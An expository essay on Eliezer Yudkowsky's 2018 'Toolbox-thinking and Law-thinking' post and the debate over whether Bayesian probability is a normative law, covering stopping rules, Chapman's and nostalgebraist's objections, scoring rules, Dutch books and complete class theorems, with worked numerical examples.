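# Toolbox-thinking and law-thinking: Yudkowsky's case for treating Bayesian probability as a law

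## Bayesian reasoning and the quarrel over it before 2018

Toolbox-thinking and law-thinking are two attitudes toward methods of reasoning. A toolbox-thinker judges each method by how well it works in its context, and sees no single standard of correct reasoning behind them all. A law-thinker looks for general truths that limit how well any method can do, whether or not anyone can carry out the best one. The names come from a 2018 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, on LessWrong, a web forum that grew up around his essays. The quarrel is older than the post, and is over whether Bayesian probability is a law of this sort, as Yudkowsky believes, or one useful method among many, as his critics do.

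### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after some evidence. It takes in the prior, which is the probability of the hypothesis beforehand, and two likelihoods: how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, and how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. What comes out is the posterior. With H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not-H) P(not-H)]

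Odds make the arithmetic easier. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and a test comes back positive for 80% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. The prior odds are 1:99. The likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable a positive result is with the disease than without it, is 80/10, or 8. Multiplying the two gives odds of 8:99, or a probability of 8/107, about 7.5%. Counting patients gives the same answer. Among 1,000 patients, 8 of the 10 who are ill test positive, and so do 99 of the 990 who are healthy, so 8 of the 107 positive results are from ill patients. Someone who moves from 1% to 7.5% on seeing a positive result has made a Bayesian update.

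Both sides accept Bayes' theorem, which follows in a line or two from the definition of conditional probability, but they disagree about where it applies. Bayesians assign probabilities to any claim a person might be unsure of. Frequentists, whose methods dominated twentieth-century statistics, use "probability" only for how often something happens in repeated trials. To them, a hypothesis is either true or false and has no probability, and they judge a statistical procedure by how often it would mislead over many uses.

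### Same data, different plans

Yudkowsky's *Beautiful Probability* (2008) opens with a case from the physicist E. T. Jaynes's *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990). Two honest medical researchers try the same treatment in different hospitals. One has a limited budget and decides in advance to stop at 100 patients. The other is a zealot for the treatment and will continue until the data show a cure rate definitely above 60%, however many patients that takes. Both stop at 100 patients with 70 cures. Should we draw different conclusions from the two experiments?

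If the true cure rate is q, a particular sequence of 70 cures and 30 failures has probability q^70 × (1 − q)^30 for either researcher. To get the probability of the overall result, we multiply this by the number of orders in which the cures could have occurred. This number is smaller for the zealot, because some orders would have made him stop earlier, but it doesn't depend on q, so it cancels when we compare two hypotheses about q. The data favor a cure rate of 70% over one of 50% by (0.7/0.5)^70 × (0.3/0.5)^30, roughly 3,700 to 1, and over one of 60% by about 8.7 to 1. These ratios are the same for both researchers, so a Bayesian with a given prior must reach the same posterior from either experiment.

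A frequentist significance test calculates how often an experiment would give a result at least as extreme as the one observed if a null hypothesis, such as "the coin is fair", were true. The calculation depends on what other results the experiment might have given, which depends on the plan for stopping. In a textbook example, a coin lands heads nine times and tails three times. If the plan was to toss it twelve times, a fair coin gives nine or more heads with probability 299/4,096, or 7.3%. If the plan was to toss until the third tail, a fair coin lasts twelve tosses or more with probability 67/2,048, or 3.3%. By the customary 5% threshold, the same twelve tosses are significant under the second plan but not under the first.

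Jaynes thought it absurd that the analysis of an experiment should depend on why the researchers stopped it. If a dozen physicists agreed to end a joint experiment at the same moment, each for a different private reason, the same data would need a dozen different analyses. Yudkowsky added that people who let a researcher's private thoughts alter the evidence have little standing to call Bayesians subjective.

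Frequentists answer that the rule for when to stop an experiment matters. *Who is allowed to cheat?* (2013), a post on the statistics blog Error Statistics, retells a Bayesian joke about an experimenter who adds trials until, at number 169, his result lies 1.96 standard deviations from the null value. The narrator doesn't find it funny, and has a point. An experimenter who may stop whenever he reaches 1.96 has many chances to get a false positive. If he can sample without limit, he is certain to get one eventually, even when there is no effect.

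Jaynes countered this by citing the statistician Jimmie Savage, who had argued that nobody can deliberately sample his way to an appreciably false conclusion. Taken literally, that is a little too strong, for the reason just given, but a bound on the likelihood ratio does hold exactly. If the true cure rate is 50%, the chance that the zealot ever sees the data favor 70% over 50% by 3,700 to 1 is at most 1 in 3,700, even if he samples forever. This bound holds only if the experimenter chooses both hypotheses before looking at the data.

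In this example, frequentists are computing the error rate of a policy, which a regulator who must set one rule for thousands of trials has good reason to want. The example doesn't show that they calculate it wrongly, but it does show that this error rate is a poor guide to what one particular table of results supports, which is what a doctor reading the two papers wants to know.

Readers of the 2008 post raised a more practical worry. If the zealot publishes only on success, there might be nineteen other zealots still at work, each with 10,000 cures in a million patients, and the pooled cure rate would be about 1%. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that biased reporting has a different likelihood function, so a Bayesian would treat it differently. That seems right, but it means the example depends on an assumption beyond the honesty Jaynes stipulated, that we would have heard of the experiment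 had it gone badly. In a later LessWrong discussion of the post, one reader compared the zealot to a scientist who throws away every coin toss that lands tails. Another answered that the zealot discards nothing that actually happened, which is the distinction the whole case depends on.

### Laws and tools in 2008

*Beautiful Probability* uses the two researchers to introduce a larger claim, which Yudkowsky sums up as "Think laws, not tools." It already contains the contrast he drew in 2018. He imagines a traditional statistician who shrugs at the conflicting answers because different tools, like a hammer and a screwdriver, give different results. Yudkowsky replies with an analogy to thermodynamics. No engine running between two heat reservoirs can be more efficient than the ideal Carnot engine. Nobody can put a Carnot engine in a car, but it would be silly to conclude that thermodynamics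 doesn't apply to cars. Similarly, the exact Bayesian calculation often takes too much computation to be practical, but any approximation to it "works to the extent that it approximates the ideal Bayesian calculation".

A set of uniqueness proofs supports the claim. The physicist Richard Cox argued in 1946 that any way of grading uncertainty that meets a few requirements that seem reasonable must be equivalent to probability theory. Yudkowsky adds that anyone who breaks the rules of probability is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. The claim also draws support from Bayesian interpretations of methods that aren't usually presented as Bayesian. Ordinary linear regression gives the best single estimate for someone who assumes bell-curve errors and a uniform prior over the parameters. Regularized regression, a variant that penalizes large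 coefficients and often predicts better, corresponds to replacing the uniform prior with a bell curve.

According to the post, no method will be more accurate than the full Bayesian calculation unless it uses knowledge that the calculation left out, in which case one should add that knowledge and run the calculation again. This is true, but the exception makes the claim hard to test, because whenever a trick from the toolbox is more accurate, a Bayesian can answer that the trick contained a prior.

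A few weeks later Yudkowsky's *Searching for Bayes-Structure* (2008) pushed the idea further. If a mind starts with no information about some part of its surroundings and later has ten bits, it must have met evidence in between and processed at least some of it in the right direction. Otherwise the information came from nowhere, which Yudkowsky compares to a wheel that spins with no source of power. He concludes that any mind that arrives at true beliefs must be doing something "at least vaguely Bayesian", though this may be visible only when the mind is viewed together with the processes around it. He concedes that knowing a piece of thinking is Bayesian isn't very helpful if you can't see how.

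### Chapman's objection

David Chapman earned a doctorate in artificial intelligence at MIT, left the field, and now writes *Meaningness*, an unfinished web book. He likes much of what LessWrong does, but in *How To Think Real Good* (Chapman, 2013) he complains that the site sometimes treats Bayesian probability as the main tool for thinking accurately, when the problem it solves is "a small and easy one".

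Chapman thinks the hard part comes before the arithmetic of Bayes' rule, when people have to say what the hypotheses are, what would count as evidence and, for a decision, which actions are open. Telling them to consider every hypothesis doesn't help, because there are too many. For each grain of sand in the universe, there is the hypothesis that this grain is the sole cause of manic depression. We dismiss these hypotheses without thinking about them or using Bayes' rule. He gives an example from his own work in drug discovery, where the task was to predict which molecules would fit a slot in a protein. Chemists described molecules by which atoms bond to which, and their predictions failed because fit depends on shape. A colleague, Ajay Jain, instead described each molecule by the distances from a set of fixed points to its surface, and an ordinary statistical method then worked very well.

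Jaynes had already dismissed this objection in 1990, when a critic complained that Bayesian methods don't create hypotheses. He replied that no other methods do either, and that one might as well fault a computer for not pushing its own button. This is a fair defense of the mathematics, but with it Jaynes concedes most of Chapman's point, which is that the main work is deciding what to ask.

Chapman's other examples are less damaging than he supposes. With his colleague Phil Agre, he wrote programs that coped with uncertain surroundings by looking when they needed a fact, without representing uncertainty at all. He notes that anyone can read the code and verify that it contains no probabilities. But *Searching for Bayes-Structure* never required a mind to contain probabilities, only to gain information about its surroundings and use it in the right direction, which a program does when it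 looks before it acts. Chapman compares this kind of defense to the God of the gaps: you don't know how you solved the problem, therefore you used Bayes. His objection has force where the Bayesian can't show the structure, but much less in a case like regression, where he can.

A later chapter of Chapman's web book *In the Cells of the Eggplant* ranks six possible claims for probability from weakest to strongest. The weakest is that it is extremely valuable in some situations and should be used when appropriate. Under the others, it is a complete and correct theory of induction, uncertainty, knowledge, or rationality, and under the strongest it applies in all circumstances. Chapman accepts only the weakest, which is a very pure form of toolbox-thinking. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist attacked the stronger claims in 2017 under the name "strong Bayesianism". None of the six is quite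 the 2008 claim that probability theory limits how accurate any method can be, including methods that don't use it.

### Does probability extend logic?

Jaynes described probability theory as extended logic, meaning that it extends the rules for "true" and "false" to everything in between. Chapman's *Probability theory does not extend logic*, an undated essay that was online by late 2016, replies that probability theory extends only propositional logic, not predicate logic, and that Cox's theorem covers only the propositional case. Propositional logic treats each statement as a whole that is either true or false, and joins statements with "and", "or" and "not". Predicate logic also represents what is inside a statement: objects, their properties and relations, and whether something holds for every object or for at least one.

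His examples come from Lewis Carroll. P(boojum | snark) = 0.4 is meant to say that any given snark has a 40% chance of being a boojum. Strictly, probabilities belong to propositions, and "snark" isn't one, so the reader has to fill in "this creature is a boojum" and "this creature is a snark." To state the generalization properly, you have to put "for all x" in front, which belongs to predicate logic.

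In a harder example, we believe that every vertebrate has exactly one father. DNA tests then make it 99% probable that Arthur is Edward's father, 99% probable that Harold is, and only 1% probable that Arthur and Harold are the same individual. According to Chapman, the question of how far our belief in the generalization should fall is outside the scope of probability theory.

The ordinary rules of probability limit how likely it can be that every vertebrate has exactly one father. If all three figures rest on the same evidence, the chance that at least one of the three findings is wrong is at most 1% + 1% + 1%, or 3%. So Edward has two distinct fathers with probability at least 97%, and, assuming he is a vertebrate, the generalization has probability at most 3%. Chapman could correctly answer that the step from "Edward has two fathers" to "not every vertebrate has exactly one" is predicate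 logic, but the 3% limit comes from the rules of probability.

The published replies differ in how much they concede. The blog post *Probability Does Extend Logic* (2016) concedes almost nothing and reads the essay as mostly a criticism of notation and of the ambiguity of English. *Probability Theory Does Not Extend Logic?* (2017), by the Bayesian data analyst Kevin Van Horn, is more careful. Van Horn agrees that probability theory doesn't extend predicate logic, and had thought the point too obvious to mention. He thinks Jaynes, who wasn't versed in mathematical logic, failed to identify which logic he was extending. In Van Horn's view, we use predicate logic to build a model of the world, and probability theory then governs how confident to be within it. A commenter objected that Cox simply assumes a single number can express the credibility of a statement, whereas rival systems use a pair.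 Van Horn answered that a newer theorem derives the single number from the requirement that the extended logic keep certain properties of propositional logic.

A commenter on LessWrong responded differently, arguing that the gap Chapman found is real but also exists in propositional logic. Suppose A and B are statements, each 50% probable, and some evidence raises A to 90%. If B restates A, the probability of "A and B" rises from 50% to 90%. If B is unrelated to A and the evidence, it rises from 25% to 45%. If B is the denial of A, it stays at zero. The change in A's probability therefore doesn't determine the change in the conjunction's without a prior over all the combinations of A and B. In a world with finitely many known objects, "every vertebrate has one father" is only a long conjunction, so it would be odd to demand more of probability theory there than for two statements joined by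 "and".

This is a good reply to the complaint about updating, but it doesn't answer the complaint about expression. Infinite domains raise another difficulty, because evidence can support a universal law only if the law's prior probability is above zero, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine the prior. Suppose a coin has a 99% chance of landing heads on each toss, independently. The probability that it lands heads forever is zero, and no finite run of heads will raise it. Suppose instead that you start with odds of 1:99 that the coin always lands heads rather than being fair. Each head doubles those odds, and after ten heads they are 1,024:99, or about 91%.

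### Baron's three kinds of model

Some of this disagreement is people talking past each other, and psychologists had a vocabulary for it well before LessWrong existed. In the 1980s, Jonathan Baron, who studies judgment and decision making, and several other writers distinguished three kinds of model. A normative model gives the standard for evaluating a judgment or decision. A descriptive model covers how people actually judge and decide. A prescriptive model is a design for doing better, given people's limits. In the medical test example, the normative answer is 7.5%. The descriptive finding is that many people say something close to 80%, because they neglect how rare the disease is. A sensible prescription is to teach them the head count of 1,000 patients. A normative model need not be a procedure that anyone could follow, just as a Carnot engine need not be something anyone could build.

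A LessWrong reader discussing Baron's textbook *Thinking and Deciding* described normative models as meant for thinkers with unlimited cognitive resources and prescriptive models as meant for thinkers with limited ones. The reader observed that the site had often focused only on normative models, though prescriptive ones seemed more useful.

This reading resolves much of the quarrel. Yudkowsky's law is normative, while Chapman's advice to collect many methods and learn when each one works is prescriptive, so a person could accept both. Some disagreement remains because Chapman's case doesn't depend on human limits. He writes that even with unlimited computation, probability theory could not reason about relationships, because it can't represent them. A thinker with unlimited resources would also still need a set of hypotheses and a prior over them before applying Bayes' rule.

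## The 2018 post and its argument

David Chapman first came across Baron's distinction in 2018, during an argument on Twitter. He had defined "rationalism" as any claim that there is an ultimate criterion for judging thoughts and actions correct or optimal, and had summed up such claims as "one weird trick to correct thinking". Julia Galef, who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, thought this inaccurate. She held that one normative model is correct in theory, but that no single rule comes close to it in practice, so people collect tricks that seem to bring them nearer. Chapman replied that rationality is a bag of tricks for different situations, not one well-defined thing. When Galef quoted a paper that used the word "normative" in Baron's sense, he called the distinction useful and "maybe key". But he wondered whether they really disagreed about the value of a normative theory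 that nobody can live up to, "even in principle".

Yudkowsky quotes the exchange in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (2018) and turns it into a dialogue between two characters he admits are stereotypes. Msr. Toolbox regards likelihood ratios as one interesting technique among many, and suspects that anyone who calls them universally best knows no other technique. Msr. Lawful answers that the exact Bayesian update is optimal even where nobody can compute it. Yudkowsky thinks Msr. Toolbox hears this as an order to always carry out Bayesian updates, because Msr. Toolbox can't see what else anyone would do with an ideal algorithm. He suspects that Msr. Lawful misunderstands too, and may think it's a trick when someone recommends a handy method while denying that it gives the true answer.

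### The maze

Most of the post is about a maze. Any maze you can get through has a shortest path, or a few that nearly tie. Its corridors also obey the triangle inequality, which means going straight from A to C is never longer than going through B. This is true even if you don't know which corridor is which, but it becomes advice only if you do know and care only about distance.

Suppose you have a poor memory and are walking through a maze with your left hand always on the wall. This left-hand rule gets you out of any maze whose walls connect the entrance to the exit. At one junction, the maze's owner truthfully tells you that the shortest path goes right. It may still be wiser to turn left, because if you cross to another wall once and then return to the rule, you may circle forever around an island of walls connected to nothing else.

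So a turn that lies on the shortest path can be the wrong turn for you. Yudkowsky argues that the shortest path is still worth thinking about. Because you know it exists, you know that the left-hand rule leaves room for improvement, and you might write a phone app that counts steps and draws a map. The app is better because it gets you out by a shorter path, and you can measure that path without knowing anything about the app. With a complete map you could walk the shortest path itself, and you couldn't shorten your route any further.

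Yudkowsky adds that once you admit some paths are shorter than others, it is hard to deny that one is shortest. This holds for a maze, because only finitely many routes don't double back. It doesn't hold in general, since some numbers above 1 are smaller than others but none is the smallest. So the fact that some ways of updating are better than others doesn't show that one is best, and the case for Bayes' rule needs a separate argument.

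The maze also doesn't answer Chapman's doubt, since a person with a map can walk the shortest path. The Carnot engine, which Yudkowsky had already used in 2008, is a closer comparison. An engine that takes in heat at 800 kelvin and gives it off at 300 kelvin can turn at most 1 − 300/800, or 62.5%, of that heat into work. It would have to run infinitely slowly to reach this limit, so no useful engine does. The limit still helps engineers. An engine that is 40% efficient can gain at most 22.5 percentage points, and engineers can look for those gains wherever it departs from Carnot's cycle. Yudkowsky's example of such a departure is heat escaping from the combustion chamber.

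This is a good answer to the doubt about unattainable norms, with one reservation. Anyone can calculate the Carnot limit from two temperatures, but calculating the exact Bayesian answer to a hard problem is usually as difficult as following it, so reasoners seldom know how far short of it they fall.

Yudkowsky closes by advising people who distrust ideals to read the laws first as plain facts. No engine is more efficient than Carnot's, for example, and this fact about heat holds even while you are playing tennis and have no reason to think about thermodynamics. Carnot's engine becomes an ideal only when somebody wants an efficient engine. He makes an exception for visions of a flourishing universe, where he supposes there is no deeper fact.

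### The expected score of an update

According to Yudkowsky, you can't get more evidence out of an observation than its likelihood ratio gives, so no update that differs from Bayes' rule can get you "a higher expected score". He doesn't work this out, but it is easy to check with the patient whose positive test leaves a 7.5% chance of disease.

A forecaster here gets a higher score for putting more probability on what turns out to be true. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of that probability, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and worse forecasts get more negative scores. The expected score of a report is 7.5% of its score if the patient is ill plus 92.5% of its score if the patient is healthy.

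| Reported chance of disease | Score if ill | Score if healthy | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (ignoring the test) | −4.61 | −0.01 | −0.35 |
| 7.5% (Bayes' rule) | −2.59 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 80% (ignoring the rarity of the disease) | −0.22 | −1.61 | −1.51 |

Ignoring the test lowers the expected score much less than misreading it does. No other report has a higher expected score than 7.5%. If p is the posterior and r the report, the expected score is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its slope in r is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is positive when r is below p and negative when r is above p, so the peak is at r = p.

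In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a scoring rule strictly proper if a forecaster maximizes her expected score only by reporting her actual probabilities. The logarithmic score meets this condition, but a score equal to the probability she gave the true outcome does not. Under that rule, someone who believes an event has a 7.5% chance would expect a score of 0.86 for reporting 7.5% and 0.925 for reporting zero. Yudkowsky doesn't state that the score must be strictly proper, but the condition is mild, because a rule that rewards people for misreporting their beliefs is a poor measure of accuracy.

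More importantly, this expectation is the reasoner's own, since the weights of 7.5% and 92.5% come from the reasoner's prior and model of the test. The calculation proves that no other update has a better expected score under those beliefs, but another update may well turn out better. If the patient is ill, for example, whoever said 80% gets by far the best score in the table.

If the prior is wrong, the person who said 80% can score better on average. Suppose that 10% of the patients at a clinic have the disease but the doctor believes that 1% do. A positive result then means disease in 8 cases out of 17, or 47%. Over many positive results, the doctor's answer of 7.5% scores an average of −1.26, while a colleague who neglects base rates and says 80% averages −0.96. If 1% of the patients are in fact ill, the doctor's expected score is also her long-run average, and nobody who sees only the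 test result can beat it. In that case the law limits performance as Carnot's does, but where the prior is only an opinion, the law is closer to a rule of consistency.

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved a general version in 2006, for any strictly proper score, with the same qualification. Updating by Bayes' rule does best "by the lights of the agent's original credence function" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Proof of Theorem 12*), meaning as judged by the probabilities the agent started with.

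Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, identified a further condition. The theorem assumes that the things you might learn exclude one another and cover every possibility, and that you are certain that whatever you learn will be true. When this fails, the best policy on learning P is to update on the fact that you learned P. In the Monty Hall puzzle, for example, a prize is behind one of three doors, you pick door 1, and a host who knows where the prize is must tell you of another door that doesn't hide it. He names door 3. If you update on "the prize isn't behind door 3", your door gets a probability of 1/2. If you update on "he told me it isn't behind door 3", your door stays at 1/3, which has the higher expected score (−0.64 against −0.69). Schoenfield's rule still uses Bayes' formula, but on a fuller description of the evidence, so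 it amends Yudkowsky's law more than it refutes it.

### Dutch books and dominated strategies

Yudkowsky interprets the coherence theorems similarly. Anyone who acts incoherently in a particular way is playing a particular kind of dominated strategy, and he says this is true "even if you own a bicycle".

A Dutch book is the plainest case. In an example from 1000-Word Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020), someone pays 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains today and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Both prices seem fair to a person who thinks rain is 50% likely and no rain is 60% likely. But the tickets cost $1.10 together and exactly one pays $1, so the buyer loses ten cents whatever the weather. If the two probabilities added up to less than one, a bookmaker could guarantee a profit by buying the tickets from that person instead.

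Yudkowsky knew that few people trade bets this way. In his 2017 essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, he treats the Dutch book as shorthand for a longer argument that assumes only that you'd rather have more apples than fewer. Someone who gives heads a 60% probability and tails 70% will value "0.8 apples if heads, 0.8 apples if tails" at 1.04 apples, and so will swap a whole apple for a guaranteed 0.8 of one. Even this assumes that people weight outcomes by multiplying them by their probabilities, which needs its own proof.

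Philosophers have raised many objections to this argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that incoherent beliefs don't lose anyone money by themselves. Someone who holds them can refuse to bet, or may meet a bookmaker who takes the wrong side of each bet and hands over a sure gain. These are fair objections to calling the person irrational, but they don't refute the theorem, which concerns only what follows if the bets go ahead. A reader who has taken Yudkowsky's advice about facts and ideals should be content with that. However, spelling out these conditions makes the theorem sound less like a law about everyone.

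He also claims that the generalization covers "every tool in the statistical toolbox", but most statistical tools don't produce betting odds. The complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s, does apply to them. Roughly, it states that under some technical conditions, either a statistical procedure does what a Bayesian with some prior would do, or another procedure dominates it.

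Always testing at the 5% level shows how this can happen. Suppose a laboratory runs small and large studies equally often, and a real effect shifts the result by one standard error in a small study and by four in a large one. With a one-sided 5% threshold for every study, the laboratory raises a false alarm in 5% of the studies where there is no effect and misses 37.5% of the real effects. If it switches to 8% for small studies and 1% for large ones, false alarms fall to 4.5% and misses to 35.2%. If each type of error does as much harm in a small study as in a large one, the laboratory has no reason to keep the old rule.

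A Bayesian with one prior and those losses would require the same likelihood ratio in every study. Under the 5% rule, a result in the small studies has to favor an effect by about 3 to 1 to count as significant, while a result in the large ones can count as significant even when it favors no effect by about 4 to 1. This is the best kind of support for law-thinking, because a working statistician can use the general theorem to see that a familiar tool is flawed and roughly where the flaw is.

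### What Yudkowsky grants

In Yudkowsky's post, Msr. Toolbox replies that because nobody can see the shortest path and everyone agrees it is good, people will start using the name to praise whatever recipe they have now. He predicts that Msr. Law will forget that "shortest" meant "best" only for someone who cares about nothing but distance, and will send a person in a wheelchair down a flight of stairs. Law will never think to cycle around the outside, which is longer but much easier. A helicopter passing overhead will baffle him, because his definition of a path didn't allow for it. He will also model mortgage-backed securities as independent because the mathematics is neater, prove that the safest slice will almost never default, and bring down his trading firm.

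The mortgage case is the most serious, because every step after the first can be correct. Suppose there are 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, and a slice that loses money only if more than 20 of them fail. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about 1 in 50 million. Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a slump, and each mortgage has a 32% chance of default in a slump and a 2% chance otherwise. The average chance of default is still 5%, but the chance of a loss is now about 1 in 10. The theorems of probability still hold, but the trader calculated his excellent expected score from a model that was wrong.

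Yudkowsky concedes that some law-thinkers need a lecture on the value of a diverse toolbox. But he says not everybody does, and that Msr. Toolbox, of all people, should consider the context before prescribing that lecture. He thinks others are so attached to their tools that they would gain from thinking about ideals they can't reach. He concludes that both styles are "metatools in the metatoolbox" and that you are better off if you can use either.

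The joke is good, and the concession seems sincere. But Msr. Toolbox was describing a tendency, and the post contains no evidence about how common it is or whether people who think in laws fall into it more often than others.

### Objections in the comments

One reader took the joke literally and asked whether Yudkowsky had just argued for toolbox-thinking after all, since metatools are tools and a metatoolbox is a toolbox. Another commenter replied that this confused several claims. Yudkowsky clearly agrees that people shouldn't base all their daily decisions on one simple algorithm. It doesn't follow that they should never, or only rarely, think in terms of rules without exceptions, and he rejects both of those claims. The reply seems right. Toolbox-thinking gives the sensible answer to the practical question of when to think about thermodynamics, but an engine obeys thermodynamics regardless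 of when you think about it.

In a related comment, a reader asked what separates a toolbox-thinker from a law-thinker who is careful about context. According to LessWrong's reference page *Law-Thinking*, both may apply Bayes' theorem, but only the law-thinker also treats it as a standard for judging the methods he uses in its place.

Other readers thought that law-thinkers mistake the model for the world. One complained that they treat the map as the territory, and so underestimate what goes wrong when somebody optimizes for straight-line distance. This reader granted that Yudkowsky had addressed the problem, but felt that he spent most of his effort elsewhere. Another suggested that a maze is a Euclidean object only after somebody has decided to model it as one, and retold Richard Feynman's story of a psychologist named Young. In 1937 Young tried to train rats to go to the third door along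 from wherever he let them in, but they kept returning to the door where the food had been. He repainted the doors, masked the smells and covered the corridor, but the rats could still find that door. He finally discovered that they were using the sound of the floor, and stopped them by laying the corridor on sand. Later experimenters ignored his work and went on trusting their mazes.

Yudkowsky has a partial defense, since he wrote "nearly-Euclidean" and kept the triangle inequality separate from any advice about where to walk. But for probability, the objection targets the weakest point of the expected-score argument, which is that the update is optimal only relative to a prior and a model. If the floor is giving the answer away, a perfect update inside the wrong model won't reveal it. A self-described toolbox-thinker similarly objected to the word "law" because people drop an ordinary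 claim of truth after one counterexample, while a claim of law tends to "wiggle" instead of breaking. That is often true of claims that a theorem applies to a particular case, though not of the theorem itself.

The most technical dispute was over which theorem justifies weighing outcomes by probabilities. In the 2017 essay, Yudkowsky names Wald's theorem as the real argument but admits he can't reduce it to a simple demonstration. A commenter on the 2018 post told him he should be citing Jimmie Savage's theorem instead. *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains that Savage's theorem is special because it derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences alone. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti took the value of money as given and derived probabilities from coherent betting, while John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took probabilities as given and derived utilities from preferences.

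Yudkowsky replied that Savage won't convince anyone who doesn't already accept that preferences should form a total preorder, meaning a consistent ranking that allows ties and in which any two options can be compared. He said coherence theorems appeal to anyone who would rather have more apples. The commenter found this baffling, because preferring more apples to fewer already ranks every possible number of apples and so assumes more than a total preorder does. Wald's theorem also starts with probabilities and numerical losses, so it can hardly provide a foundation for probability.

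The commenter is right about the logic. Wald assumes that we know how probable each result is in each state of the world, and his theorem derives the prior. It offers little to someone who doubts that uncertainty calls for probabilities at all. But a frequentist statistician already accepts the likelihoods and the losses and objects only to the prior, so Wald is the better choice for answering Msr. Toolbox and his p-values. In July 2018, about six weeks after the post, the alignment researcher Abram Demski defended complete class theorems in *Complete Class* (2018) as a more purely consequentialist foundation for decision theory. The commenter was not persuaded, and thought that when Demski went beyond Wald's original theorem he was building a new system similar to Savage's, and only for a finite number of possible states.

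Several people doubted that Chapman had been arguing with LessWrong. One quoted tweets in which he wrote that by "rationalists" he mainly meant a tradition going back to the ancient Greeks, with the logical positivists of the early twentieth century as its most typical members, rather than the community that grew out of the site. He thought much of that community's best work was "meta-rational" in his sense. Others pointed out that he had criticized LessWrong by name in earlier essays.

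Commenters also found Chapman's definition of a "system", which was roughly a set of rules that a person can consciously follow and that would fit in a book weighing less than ten kilograms. If he is denying that good thinking has a system in this sense, Yudkowsky and Galef agree with him, since neither believes in a recipe for every occasion. But Chapman's definition of rationalism on Twitter was broader. It covered any ultimate criterion of correct thinking, whether or not anyone could follow it, and the law Yudkowsky defends is such a criterion.

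## Replies on whether Bayes' rule is the right law, 2018 to 2026

In September 2018, LessWrong readers discussed an essay against Bayesianism by nostalgebraist (2017), and one of them cited Yudkowsky's post as a rebuttal. The essay distinguishes weak Bayesianism, the view that priors and updates are very often the right tool in statistics and machine learning, from strong Bayesianism. The strong view is that they are the single correct way to do science and inductive inference, so any method that works is Bayesian whether or not its users realize it. nostalgebraist thought the weak view might well be true and the strong one "dead wrong". He wanted to judge the power of such a tool by "some metric other than how Bayesian it is".

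A commenter called strong Bayesianism a straw man that *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* had already addressed. nostalgebraist disagreed, arguing that the theorems behind the law assume a reasoner who has a complete set of hypotheses and knows all the logical relations between them. In most practical problems nobody can write down all those hypotheses and relations, so the question of whether someone followed the laws usually has no definite answer. Writing down even some of them takes time and computation, so the reasoner also has to decide whether to try. nostalgebraist compared citing these theorems to telling someone who has no oracle what is optimal for people who have one.

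nostalgebraist's objection goes further than Chapman's doubt about norms that nobody can meet. In Yudkowsky's maze, the corridors have lengths whether or not anyone has measured them, so there is a shortest path. nostalgebraist suspects that a person's half-formed beliefs have nothing corresponding to those lengths.

The commenter took the oracle literally, as an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. A computer with this halting oracle could decide which statements are provable in ordinary arithmetic. That theorem is true and useful to logicians, though nobody can build the device. nostalgebraist accepted this, but said that any piece of mathematics might be relevant somewhere, which is weak support for something as ambitious as Bayesianism.

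Pressed for specifics, the commenter guessed that Bayesian thinking helps with 50–80% of nontrivial problems about what to believe, and described some indirect uses. One is to show people who can't agree on a prior when their disagreement hardly matters. If the evidence favors a theory by 10,000 to 1, priors of 1% and 50% become posteriors of 99.0% and 99.99%. Another is to detect inconsistent beliefs. If you are 60% sure that a colleague will resign, but expect to be about 80% sure after tomorrow's meeting however it goes, your beliefs are inconsistent, and it is worth finding out where. Nostalgebraist's objection doesn't rule out this second use, because you can check a few related beliefs without writing out all the others.

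### California in 2100

nostalgebraist also argued that probabilities can misrepresent what a person knows even at a single moment. When he asks himself how plausible something is, he gets answers like "very likely" or "pretty likely". He might find A very likely, B pretty likely, and "A and B" also pretty likely. That is harmless as a rough grading. But if "pretty likely" means 80%, then B and "A and B" have the same probability, and B without A is impossible, which he never believed. He can repair this, but he knows so many logical facts that he expects to keep finding new leaks.

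Another commenter thought that repairing the leaks was just Bayesian updating, and worked through an example from the essay. Suppose you think it 98% likely that California will be a US state in 2100 and 98% likely that the US will exist then, and you treat the two as independent because you haven't thought about the connection. Then you notice that California can't be a US state unless the US exists, so you rule out the impossible combination and scale up the probabilities of the others.

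| In 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The US exists and California is a state | 96.04% | 97.96% |
| California is a US state but there is no US | 1.96% | 0% |
| The US exists and California is not a state | 1.96% | 2.00% |
| Neither | 0.04% | 0.04% |

California's statehood is now 97.96% likely and the survival of the US 99.96% likely, so the probabilities now differ in the right direction. The commenter admitted that the numbers still look fake, but attributed this to the ignorant prior and expected more data to correct it.

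nostalgebraist conceded that the procedure is possible and technically Bayesian. His complaint was that the starting prior never described anyone's beliefs. It isn't agnostic about the implication, to which it gives a probability of 98.04%. Anyone who looked at the second row and asked "do I really believe this?" would notice the problem immediately.

He then wrote code to test longer chains of implications. Suppose several statements each start at 70%, independently, and you learn that each one implies the next. The last can now be false only if all of them are false, so its probability rises to 95% with three statements, 99% with five, and 99.988% with ten. If ten statements start at 50% instead, the implications leave eleven equally likely combinations, and the last statement is true in ten of them. You could easily think of a long chain that ends in "the US will exist in 2100", and so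 become almost certain of it without learning anything about the US.

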